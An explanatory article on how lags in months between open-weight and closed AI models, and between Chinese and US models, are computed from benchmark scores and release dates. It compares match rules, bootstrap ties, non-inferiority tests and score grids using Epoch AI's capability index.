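# How match rules, score noise and infrequent releases affect measured lags between AI developers

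## How a lag in months is read from scores and release dates

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It added that the same data would give six months under a stricter rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Such a lag is the time between one side reaching a level of performance and another side matching it. Researchers compute it from models' public test scores and release dates.

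The two sides are usually open-weight and closed models, or Chinese and American ones. A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI counts a release as open-weight if the developer makes the weights public. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, although the developer may keep the training data and code secret. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and users reach the model only through an interface the developer controls. These two divisions overlap a good deal. In a comparison of the two countries, Epoch AI observed that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the American models at the frontier are closed.

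The lag also matters to governments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes it as preparation time in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), because cyber defenders can work with the most capable closed models for some months before anyone can download a similar model without the same safeguards.

### The chart and its vocabulary

Every lag is read from a chart with release dates on the horizontal axis and scores on the vertical axis. As an invented example, suppose that five models have all taken the same test.

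| Model | Side | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Leader | 1 January | 100 |
| L2 | Leader | 1 May | 106 |
| F1 | Follower | 1 July | 101 |
| L3 | Leader | 1 October | 112 |
| F2 | Follower | 1 December | 107 |

A side's frontier is the best score any of its models has reached by a given date. The leader's frontier is 100 from 1 January, then rises to 106 on 1 May and 112 on 1 October. It stays flat between those dates because nothing new comes out, so its graph over time looks like a staircase. The follower's staircase is lower and further to the right, with steps on 1 July and 1 December.

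A record-holder is a model that had its side's best score when it came out. All five models in the example are record-holders. If the leader had also released a small, cheap model in June with a score of 103, that model would not be a record-holder and would not change the staircase.

The lag is the horizontal distance between the two staircases. The leader reached 100 on 1 January and the follower first scored at least 100 on 1 July, so the lag at that score is six months. The leader reached 106 on 1 May and the follower matched it on 1 December, a lag of seven months. The follower had not reached 112 by 31 December, so on that date an observer can say only that the lag at 112 will be longer than three months, which statisticians call a censored observation.

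The score gap is the vertical distance between the staircases on a single date. It is five points on 15 July (106 against 101), eleven on 15 October and five again on 15 December. The gap more than doubled between July and October because only the leader released anything in that period.

The same method can compare any two developers or groups of developers. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a post of June 2026, draws the staircases for open-weight and closed models, and then for two closed developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The lag between these two companies can be negative, because either may reach a given score first.

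### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single test suits every model released over several years, although the example assumed one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking the answers. Early models score close to zero on a hard benchmark and later models score close to full marks on an easy one, so in both cases the scores don't separate better models from worse ones.

Epoch's way around this is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks. The statistical model behind it assigns each AI model one number, its capability, and each benchmark two, a difficulty and a slope. An S-shaped (logistic) curve then links them:

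expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 140 should score about 12% and a model at 160 about 88%. Models at 180 and 190 should both score above 99%, so their results would barely differ. The fitting procedure searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match all the results Epoch has collected. Difficulties can be inferred from the results, rather than set by hand, because some models have been tested on several benchmarks of different difficulty.

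Scores on Epoch's index have no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. Epoch intends a ten-point step to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The average score gap between open-weight and closed models in the first five months of 2026 was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

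In Epoch AI's list of record-holders, the top score rises in steps. GPT-4 holds the record at 126.19 in March 2023, and the record doesn't change for almost a year. It then rises four times in under four months, to 126.51 with Claude 3 Opus (29 February 2024), 127.61 with GPT-4 Turbo (9 April), 128.80 with GPT-4o (13 May) and 130 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June). Many releases don't set a record. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini came out in March 2026 with a score of 148.74, twelve days after the company's GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 157.73.

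A lag in months on this index depends on scores that can change. Epoch refits all the data jointly when new results arrive, so a model's score can shift even if its own results stay the same. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 144.60 in the table behind the comparison of the United States and China, which runs to December 2025, and 146.46 in the May 2026 table. The increase may be due to refitting, new results for the model, or both.

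A model also needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, so new models can be missing from the chart for a while. In October 2025, Epoch AI could not yet score two recent open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, and warned that the gap between open-weight models and the best closed models probably looked larger than it was. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, also had no score in the May 2026 table.

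### From the chart to a number of months

The calculation has five steps, and error can enter at each of them.

Measuring a lag begins with scoring the models. The ECI is one such score, but others have used quite different measures. AISI took the average success rate on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, and also counted how many steps of a simulated network attack each model completed. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, combined a suite of benchmarks into an aggregate measure. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote with Jaeho Lee for Epoch in October 2026, used a version of the ECI for cybersecurity. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used METR's time horizons in a September 2026 report, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Any such score is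 an estimate from a limited number of tasks. For example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 has an ECI of 151.60, with a confidence interval from 148.44 to 159.28.

The next choice is where on the chart to measure the lag. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 study of 17 benchmarks, uses fixed score levels, spaced five percentage points apart on most of the benchmarks. Epoch's October 2025 analysis measured the horizontal distance between the two staircases across the whole range of scores that both cover. Its May 2026 analysis took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the last date on which the closed frontier had been no better.

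The daily method gives different readings from the ones above. In the invented example, the follower's best score on 1 July is 101, and the leader was last at or below 101 on 30 April, so the lag is two months. The follower releases nothing more until December, so the lag grows daily to seven months on 30 November, then drops back to two months when F2 is released on 1 December. Because the lag varies with the score and the day at which it is measured, the choice of scores or days can raise or lower the result.

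The next step is to apply a match rule, which decides whether a follower's score counts as equal to a leader's. The example uses the simplest rule, that the follower must score at least as high as the leader. Epoch's published figures use more lenient rules, which let the follower score slightly lower. If F1 had scored 99 instead of 101, the simplest rule would not count a match with L1 until F2 came out in December, and the lag at 100 would be eleven months instead of six. An error of a point or two in a score can thus change the lag by the whole interval between two releases.

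The lag is the time from the release of the leader's first model at the chosen level to the release of the follower's first model to match it. *How far behind are open models* gives an example in which OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts in days. But a model can have more than one date. Epoch's table lists OpenAI's o3 with a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, so a lag measured from the wrong one is off by almost four months.

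To plot a trend, each completed lag must also be assigned a date. The 4.3-month lag could be dated to September 2024, when the leader's model appeared, or to January 2025, when the follower's did. The study uses January. Its lags therefore measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open ones. The data cannot yet show how long open models will take to match today's closed ones.

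The last step is to average the lags. In the example, the lags of six and seven months average six and a half months, while the daily readings for the same five models from 1 July to 31 December average a little over four. An average can also look better supported than it is. Epoch's May 2026 figure covers 148 days, but the trend in the daily readings changes only when one of a small number of models comes out.

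### Published lags

The table lists lags that research groups, government institutes and individual writers published for data from 2023 onwards. "Private" benchmarks have questions that are not publicly accessible.

| Who | Date | Follower and leader | Lag | Match rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight, closed | 3.5 months | No significant difference |
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Chinese, US | 7 months | Within one point |
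| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight, closed | 4 months | Not significantly worse |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight, closed | 6 months | Strictly higher score |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, frontier | About 8 months | Similar aggregate capability |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Open-weight, closed | 8–10 months (private benchmarks), 4–6 months (public) | Same threshold crossed |
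| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight, closed (cyber) | 4–7 months | Comparable task performance |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open-weight, closed | 4.4 months | Fitted time horizons |
| Barry | October 2026 | Open-weight, closed (cyber) | 6–7 months | Similar index score |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, proprietary frontier | 93 days | Earlier score reached |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, proprietary frontier | 177 days | Earlier score reached |

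## Three rules for deciding that a follower has matched

Epoch AI has published lags using three match rules. In the formulas, F is the follower's score, L is the leader's score and m is a margin in points.

| Rule | The follower has matched if | Published lag |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | F > L | 6 months (open-weight and closed, May 2026) |
| Fixed margin | F ≥ L − m, with m = 1 | 7 months (Chinese and US, data to December 2025) |
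| Statistical tie | F is higher than L in at least 5% of bootstrap samples | 4 months (open-weight and closed, May 2026) |

The seven-month figure covers different models and a longer period, so only the four and the six show the effect of the rule alone.

A slightly more lenient rule often leaves the measured lag unchanged. But if it lets the follower match one more of the leader's models, the lag shrinks by the full time between that model and the leader's next record. These intervals are uneven for the closed frontier in Epoch AI's May 2026 table.

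| Closed record-holder | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.27 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 148.13 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.19 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.63 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 |
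| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.35 |

### Exact score

The exact rule doesn't require choosing a margin or significance level, and anyone with the published scores can repeat the calculation. It is suited to finding when the follower's best estimate first overtook the leader's.

GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, shows where this goes wrong. It came out on 7 April 2026 with a score of 149.94. (The table leaves its accessibility field blank but lists its predecessor, GLM-5, as open-weight.) Its lag runs from the day the closed frontier first rose above 149.94, which is in effect how Epoch's daily method measures it. Measuring from the release of the model it had matched would give a longer lag.

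The closed frontier passed 149.94 on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a score of 150.00. 7 April is 243 days, or 8.0 months, later.

GLM-5.1 scored 0.06 points below GPT-5. If it had scored 0.07 points higher, it would have overtaken GPT-5, and its lag, measured from GPT-5 Pro in October, would have been 6.0 months. If it had scored 0.28 points higher, it would have overtaken GPT-5 Pro as well, and the lag would have been 4.6 months.

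Nobody can measure a model's ability that finely. GLM-5.1's confidence interval, 147.55 to 157.07, is more than 150 times as wide as the shortfall. DeepSeek-V3.2's score changed by almost two points between two editions of Epoch's data.

The exact rule can also miss real progress. GLM-5.1 scored 1.72 points higher than the previous best open-weight model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 148.22. But both scores lie between those of o3-pro and GPT-5, so the rule measures the lag from 7 August 2025 for either model, and the release of GLM-5.1 did not change the measured lag.

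These errors should partly cancel over many comparisons, because a follower that falls just short gets a lag that is too long and one that barely matches gets a lag that is too short. But there are few comparisons to average. Only four models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6) held the open-weight record during the 148 days of Epoch's May analysis, so one near miss can affect the average for weeks.

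### A fixed margin

A margin allows a near miss to count as a match. In its comparison of the United States and China, Epoch AI treats two models as equal if their scores are within one ECI point. Under this rule, the lag calculated for each day ranges from 4 to 14 months.

With a one-point margin, GLM-5.1 matches every closed model scoring up to 150.94, which now includes both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. The lag therefore starts at the release of Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and falls from 8.0 months to 4.6.

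The margin affects Kimi K2.6 quite differently. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.60. The closed frontier first passed that score with Gemini 3 Pro, so the exact rule gives a lag of 153 days, or 5.0 months. A one-point margin raises the threshold to 152.60, but Gemini 3 Pro is still above it at 153.45, so the lag stays at 5.0 months. A two-point margin raises the threshold to 153.60, just above Gemini 3 Pro's score. The lag then runs from the GPT-5.2 models, released on 11 December 2025, and falls to 4.3 months. A three-point margin raises the threshold to 154.60, which closed models first passed on 5 February 2026, and the lag falls to 2.4 months.

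The table gives the lags at several margins. Its last column repeats Epoch's daily calculation for 1 January to 28 May 2026, using the published scores and counting GLM-5.1 as open-weight.

| Margin (points) | GLM-5.1 (months) | Kimi K2.6 (months) | Daily average (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

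However, a margin only moves near misses to a different score. At a margin of five points, Kimi K2.6's bar is 156.60, and Gemini 3.1 Pro clears it by 0.03. Raising the margin to 5.1 points would mean measuring the lag from GPT-5.4 Pro instead, which would shorten it from 2.0 months to 1.5.

Averaging over days doesn't fully protect against this either. Kimi K2.5 was the best open-weight model for 70 of the 148 days. With a two-point margin, it matches any model scoring up to 150.22, and GPT-5 Pro scored 0.01 below that. With a margin of 1.98, GPT-5 Pro is no longer matched, and the daily average rises from 4.3 months to 4.9. Similarly, in the US–China comparison, the best Chinese score was Qwen3-Max's 145.28, which was 1.48 points below o3's 146.76. Under the one-point rule, o3 was therefore still unmatched in December 2025, eight months after its release. With a 1.5-point margin, it would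 have counted as matched in September.

So the margin needs a justification of its own, and there are two quite different ways to give one. The better one is practical. 

An analyst can set the margin at the largest difference in ability that wouldn't matter to users. If five points double the time horizon, as they roughly did when the index launched, one point makes it about 15% longer and three points about 50% longer. An analyst who thinks a 15% longer time horizon wouldn't matter to users can defend a margin of one point. With a margin of five points, a model would count as matching one with twice its time horizon.

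The other justification is measurement error, and one point looks small compared with that error. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, GPT-5 scored 150.00 at its medium reasoning setting and 148.45 at its high one. More reasoning is unlikely to have made the model worse, so much of this 1.55-point difference is probably noise.

A fixed margin suits the question of when the follower came close enough for some purpose. Readers can see the margin and disagree with it. However, the margin is the same for every pair of models, even when one has results on dozens of benchmarks and the other has results on four.

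### A statistical tie

The tie rule adapts the tolerance to the data. For its main May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI counts a closed model as matched unless it is significantly better than the open-weight one. It tests this with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data at random and repeating the calculation. The procedure for one open-weight model is as follows:

1. Take the full set of benchmark results, each of which is one model's score on one benchmark.
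2. Draw results from this set at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some results come up several times and others not at all.
3. Refit the index to the resampled results. Every model gets a new score, and every benchmark a new difficulty and slope.
4. Compare the open-weight model's new score with the new score of each past closed record-holder.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and count how often the open-weight model comes out ahead of each record-holder.
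6. Count a record-holder as matched if the open-weight model beats it in at least 5% of the resamples.

The lag for a given day is then the time since the most recent date on which the closed frontier passed this test.

The 5% threshold is lenient toward the follower. The open-weight model counts as having matched the closed model if it wins just 50 of 1,000 resamples. Epoch accordingly describes such a model as having "plausibly caught up".

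The average lag is four months under this rule and six under the exact rule. Both averages use the same scores, release dates and period, so the two-month difference comes entirely from the choice of rule.

The published scores give an average lag of 7.0 months under the exact rule, rather than Epoch's six (see the table of margins). They do reproduce Epoch's average score gap (8.1 points against a published 8), so the difference probably comes from some detail of how Epoch computed the six-month figure. Margins of two and three points give average lags of 4.3 and 3.8 months, which suggests that the tie rule worked much like a fixed margin of two to three points. This equivalence is only rough, because the scores don't quite reproduce Epoch's result under the exact rule.

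The tie rule is useful for finding the most recent closed model that an open-weight model might plausibly have matched. A cyber defender might well want to know this, because preparing too early usually does less harm than preparing too late. But the resulting lag is close to the shortest the data allow, and readers can easily mistake it for a best estimate when it is reported as "an average of four months". Epoch also notes that its figure may understate the true gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs don't always release their most capable models. The tie rule is lenient, so it also tends to make the gap look smaller.

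### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

Most readers have the published table but not the bootstrap samples, so they may be tempted to call the result a tie if the two models' confidence intervals overlap.

Kimi K2.6's interval runs from 148.44 to 159.28 and GPT-5.5's from 155.43 to 165.84, so they overlap by almost four points. Kimi K2.6's interval also overlaps with that of GPT-5.5 Pro, the highest-scoring model in the table. By this test, open-weight models had no lag in late May 2026.

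Yet Epoch AI estimates that the average score gap over the five months was eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, well above zero. That interval is for an average over many days and several models, not for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 alone. Still, those two are 6.6 points apart, and it would be odd if the data showed a clear gap on average but none between them.

The shortcut fails because an interval on one score describes the uncertainty in that score, whereas a match depends on the uncertainty in the difference. For any two uncertain quantities A and B,

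Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if A and B tend to be too high or too low together. When two models share most of their error, the covariance is large and the difference between their scores is much more certain than either score.

Five invented resamples show the effect.

| Resample | Follower | Leader | Follower minus leader |
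|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 151 | −3 |
| 2 | 152 | 154 | −2 |
| 3 | 155 | 159 | −4 |
| 4 | 150 | 153 | −3 |
| 5 | 158 | 161 | −3 |

The follower's score ranges from 148 to 158 and the leader's from 151 to 161, so the ranges overlap heavily. But the leader scores higher every time, by between two and four points. The variances are 12.64 for the follower and 14.24 for the leader, and the covariance is 13.24. The variance of the difference is therefore 12.64 + 14.24 − 2 × 13.24 = 0.40.

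This is why Epoch pairs the samples, comparing the two models only within the same resample. If it compared every follower score in the table with every leader score, the follower would win 7 of the 25 comparisons, or 28%. That would count as a match under the 5% rule, even though the follower never wins a paired comparison.

Much of the error in index scores can be shared between models. If a resample makes a hard benchmark look harder, every model that did well on it moves up. The May table is consistent with this, since nearly all the top models' intervals are lopsided in the same way. Kimi K2.6's interval extends 3.2 points below its score and 7.7 above, GPT-5.5's 2.8 below and 7.6 above, and Claude Opus 4.7's 3.1 below and 7.9 above. This similarity would be expected if uncertainty about the top of the scale affected all these models at once, but it doesn't prove that their errors move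 together.

Comparing two editions of the data supports the same conclusion. In the December 2025 table behind Epoch AI's US–China analysis, the intervals for Kimi K2 Thinking (142.80 to 146.99) and GPT-5.1 (148.43 to 151.94) don't overlap. In the May 2026 table, the intervals (142.44 to 152.09 and 146.98 to 156.51) overlap by about five points, though the difference between the models' scores shrank only from 5.2 to 4.1.

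The likely reason is how Epoch handled the scale. The December table gives no intervals for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that fix the scale, which suggests that Epoch held both in place in every resample. Both have intervals in the May table. If the whole scale can shift and stretch between resamples, each model's interval widens, but subtracting one score from another cancels much of that movement. The overlap test would then give a different result for the same two models mainly because of how Epoch fixed the scale.

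A rough calculation for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 shows how much the covariance could matter. If their published intervals are 90% intervals, and we treat them as symmetric although they aren't quite, the standard deviations are about 3.3 and 3.2 points. With independent errors, the standard deviation of the difference would be 4.6 points, and the 90% interval around the gap of 6.6 would run from −0.9 to 14.1, which includes zero. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the standard deviation falls to 2.0 and the interval runs from 3.3 to 10.0.

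Checking whether two scores' intervals overlap is too lenient a test for a match, even when the errors are independent. Two 90% intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the scores are 3.3 standard deviations apart, but the 90% interval on the difference excludes zero once they are 2.3 apart. This gap is larger when the scores share error.

### Noisier data give a shorter lag

Pairing solves the problem of shared error, but it can't fix another problem with the tie rule. The rule counts a match whenever the data don't show that the leader is better. This can happen because the models are close or because the data are too poor to separate them.

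The effect is easy to calculate if the error in the difference roughly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The follower then wins at least 5% of the resamples when

F ≥ L − 1.645 × s

This is the fixed-margin rule with a margin proportional to the noise. The table applies it to Kimi K2.6 on its release date and, for simplicity, uses the same s for every closed model.

| s (points) | Equivalent margin (points) | Kimi K2.6's lag (months) |
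|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 0 |

Kimi K2.6 scores 151.60 in every row, so the lag falls from five months to zero only because the quality of the measurement changes. In the last row, the margin is large enough for Kimi K2.6 to count as matching GPT-5.4 Pro, the best closed model available on 20 April.

If two research groups measured the same models, the one that ran fewer tests could therefore report a shorter lag. A lag could also appear to grow over the years only because testing improved. With perfect data the tie rule becomes the exact rule, so part of the difference between Epoch's estimates of four and six months should disappear as benchmark coverage improves, even if open-weight models fall no further behind.

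Noise in a single score can also affect the measured lag. In the May table, GPT-5.2 Pro scores 0.74 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, but its interval is wider, and its lower bound is 0.64 points below Gemini 3 Pro's. Depending on how the errors are paired, a follower might tie more easily with GPT-5.2 Pro than with Gemini 3 Pro. Since Epoch uses the most recent date that passes the test, one poorly measured record-holder could shorten the lag even if an earlier, weaker model were still significantly better than the follower.

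### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

Medical statisticians faced the same difficulty with drug trials. Suppose the maker of a new drug wants to show that it works about as well as a more expensive standard drug. An ordinary trial that finds no significant difference is weak evidence for this, because a trial with very few patients would rarely find a significant difference between any two drugs. Counting such a result as success would give a careless maker a reason to run a small trial.

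A non-inferiority trial avoids this by fixing a margin before the results come in. The margin, usually written Δ, is the largest loss of benefit that doctors would accept in exchange for the new drug's other advantages. The new drug passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference in benefit (new drug minus standard drug) lies above −Δ. A small trial gives a wide interval, which probably extends below −Δ, so the drug would probably fail.

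An equivalence test also sets a limit on the other side, so the whole confidence interval must lie between −Δ and +Δ. Regulators test generic drugs this way. They typically divide the amount of drug absorbed from the generic by the amount absorbed from the original, and require the 90% confidence interval for that ratio to lie between 80% and 125%.

For lags, non-inferiority is the closer analogy, since a follower that is better than the leader has certainly caught up. With the same normal approximation as before, the rule would be

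F ≥ L − Δ + 1.645 × s

The noise term now has the opposite sign, so more noise makes a match harder to establish and lengthens the lag. With a margin of three points, Kimi K2.6's lag would be 2.4 months if the scores had no noise. It would be 5.0 months if the noise had a standard deviation of one or two points, 8.4 months with three, and 10.3 months with four. Under the tie rule, the same increase in noise shortened the lag from 5.0 months to zero.

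The tie rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the leader is still ahead, while a non-inferiority rule puts it on anyone who claims that the follower has caught up, so neither rule is neutral. A company deciding whether to replace a closed model with an open-weight one would probably want the non-inferiority rule, because the company would suffer if the replacement turned out to be worse. A government estimating how soon a dangerous capability might become freely available has more reason to prefer the tie rule.

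Lag researchers could also borrow the practice of setting the margin before seeing the results. Kimi K2.6's lag is 4.3 months with a margin of two points and 2.4 months with a margin of three, and an analyst who has seen both lags can find a reason to choose either margin.

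## Choosing the score levels at which the lag is read

An analyst can fix a grid of score levels, such as every five percentage points on a benchmark, instead of comparing models in pairs. The lag at each level is the time between the leader's first model to reach it and the follower's first model to do so. This method needs no margin, but near misses affect it as they do the exact rule.

The lag between OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 is 4.3 months at every score level that o1-preview was the first closed model to reach and R1 the first open one. R1 doesn't have to equal o1-preview's score. If o1-preview had scored 58% on some benchmark and R1 51%, the lag would be 4.3 months at the 50% level and still growing at the 55% level.

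Something like this happened on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier post about that benchmark alone, found that R1 did not fully catch up with OpenAI's new reasoning models. A revised R1 in May 2025 also fell short of o1, and eleven months after o1-preview came out, no open model had matched its advance. The same pair of releases can therefore give a finished lag of 4.3 months at one score level and an unfinished lag of more than eleven months at a neighbouring level.

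The same post shows that the date from which the lag is measured can be uncertain too. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but the earliest version still available that could handle WeirdML's long inputs dates from 13 June. Llama 3.1 405B, the first open model to match GPT-4 on the benchmark, came out on 23 July 2024. The lag is therefore 13.3 months if measured from the June version and 16.3 months if measured from the original release.

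### How 17 benchmarks gave about 110 lags

*How far behind are open models* applied the grid to nine public and eight private benchmarks, usually with levels five points apart. For METR's time horizons, the levels are in minutes. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, the levels are closer together because several models had similar scores.

They counted only one score level when the same closed model and the same open model were the first of their kind to reach several levels of one benchmark. They also rejected levels that an untested model would probably have reached first. Missing an earlier closed model makes the measured lag too short, because the lag should start from that model's earlier date, and missing an earlier open model makes it too long.

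Deciding what an untested model would have scored takes judgement. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge, for each score level, whether the recorded models could plausibly have been the first to cross it. They then reviewed its decisions and overruled some, always to accept a level it had rejected. About 110 lags remained. The code, the data and the reason for each decision are public, so readers can redo the selection.

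The scores behind the crossings vary in quality. An audit in the study's appendix found that on six of the 17 benchmarks, one independent evaluator had run every model under comparable settings. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, all the open models' crossings came from scores that the researchers had added by hand from public or self-reported sources. If a developer reports a flattering score for an open model, the measured lag is too short.

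The researchers plotted each lag at the follower's release date and drew smoothed trend curves, one for private benchmarks and one for public ones. Each point on a curve is a weighted average of the lags, with those from nearby dates counting most. The lag was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. If only Chinese open models are counted, the lag is notably longer before July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, and nearly the same after that.

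Both curves have 90% bootstrap bands. The study gives its latest lags, 8–10 months on private benchmarks and 4–6 on public ones, only as rough figures, so those ranges aren't necessarily 90% intervals. The bands also can't show how much the answer depends on the choice of levels, because the bootstrap resamples the lags but keeps the same grid of levels. The study also notes that the first model to cross a level tends to have a lucky score, and the bands don't correct this bias.

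### Moving and refining the grid

An invented benchmark with five models shows how much the grid can matter.

| Model | Side | Month of release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Leader | 0 | 33% |
| L2 | Leader | 4 | 38% |
| F1 | Follower | 9 | 37% |
| L3 | Leader | 10 | 59% |
| F2 | Follower | 13 | 61% |

With levels every five percentage points from 30% to 55%, L1 and F1 are the first to reach 30%, with a lag of nine months. L2 and F1 are the first to reach 35%, with a lag of five months. L3 and F2 are the first to reach all four levels from 40% to 55%, with a lag of three months each time. The next table shows the same calculation for other grids. Its third column counts each pair of models once, as in the study, and its last column counts every level.

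| Levels | Lags of the pairs found (months) | Average, each pair once | Average, every level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 35, … 55 | 9, 5, 3 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 33, 38, … 58 | 9, 9, 3 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 30, 40, 50 | 9, 3 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Every point from 30 to 59 | 9, 5, 9, 3 | 6.5 | 4.3 |

Moving the grid up by three points replaces the 35% level with one at 38%. F1 reached 35% but not 38%, so L2's lag is now measured to the release of F2 and grows from five months to nine. The coarse grid has no level between L1's score and L2's, so it gives no lag for L2.

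The grid also determines the weight of L3's jump of 21 points. If every level counts, the jump supplies four of the six lags on the first grid and pulls the average down to 4.3 months. Counting each pair of releases once reduces its share to a third. A large advance arguably deserves more weight than a small one, but counting every level makes the average depend mostly on one pair.

Even on a fine grid, the average lag depends on whether every level counts or each pair counts once. When every level counts, the average approaches the area between the two staircases divided by the height of the range, which is 4.1 months here. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate is an average of this kind, although it also treats statistical ties as matches. When each pair counts once, a finer grid adds pairs that hold only over a narrow range of scores. L2 and F2 form a pair only because F1 missed L2's score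 by one point, yet that pair accounts for a quarter of the average on the finest grid.

Score levels spaced evenly in percentage points aren't evenly spaced in capability. On the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, with the slope of 0.2 from the earlier hypothetical benchmark, going from 45% to 50% takes one ECI point and going from 90% to 95% takes 3.7. An evenly spaced percentage grid therefore samples capability more densely in the middle of a benchmark's range than near the top.

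### One release that crosses several levels

In the comments under the study, a reader asked what would happen if DeepSeek V4 Pro received an official ARC-AGI-2 score of 40% or 52%. CAISI had measured 46%, but Håvard Tveit Ihle, who runs WeirdML and replied for the study, was reluctant to use that result because CAISI had tested the models under different settings. By the reader's figures, CAISI's scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were about six points below the official ones. That gap is larger than one step on a five-point grid, so mixing the two sources could easily end a measured lag at the wrong release.

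Ihle explained that V4 Pro, at 40%, would cross many levels at once. He would drop the duplicates and any level that another open model would probably have crossed sooner if someone had tested it. Each remaining level would add a lag dated to V4 Pro's release on 24 April 2026. The reader suggested that V4 Pro would then be about five months behind three closed models (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Deep Think and Claude Opus 4.5) and eight to nine months behind Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro. Ihle thought that sounded right.

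By the release dates in Epoch's tables, V4 Pro came out 9.5 months after Grok 4 and 6.5 months after GPT-5 Pro. The four lags would average about 6.1 months using Grok 4 and 5.4 months using GPT-5 Pro. All four would rest on a single V4 Pro score, so an error in that score could affect them together.

The same reader asked how Kimi K2.5 could have a ten-month lag on this benchmark when Grok 4 had outscored it and was less than seven months older. Ihle answered that the study counts every gap a new open model closes. K2.5 itself was less than ten months behind, but it was the first open model to cross a score level set about ten months earlier.

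Some analysts avoid this by reading the lag only at the follower's own score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this for the 23 open models that had set a record on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another score that combines several benchmarks. The lags ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3. Robin Haselhorst reads the ECI the same way. Each record-holder gives one lag, so there is no grid to choose. But this method ignores the older gaps that a release closes, so it will often give shorter lags than a grid does. It also leaves out every level above the follower's best score. In yaroslavvb's data from June 2026, the best open model, GLM-5.2, scored 51 and trailed the first closed model at that level by 3.4 months, but the best closed model had already scored 60.

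### Dating a lag by the follower or the leader

The same exercise works on real models, using the scores in Epoch AI's May 2026 table. The next table uses exact scores and levels spaced one ECI point apart, counts GLM-5.1 as open-weight, and ends on 28 May 2026.

| ECI level | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | o3-pro, 10 June 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 7.6 |
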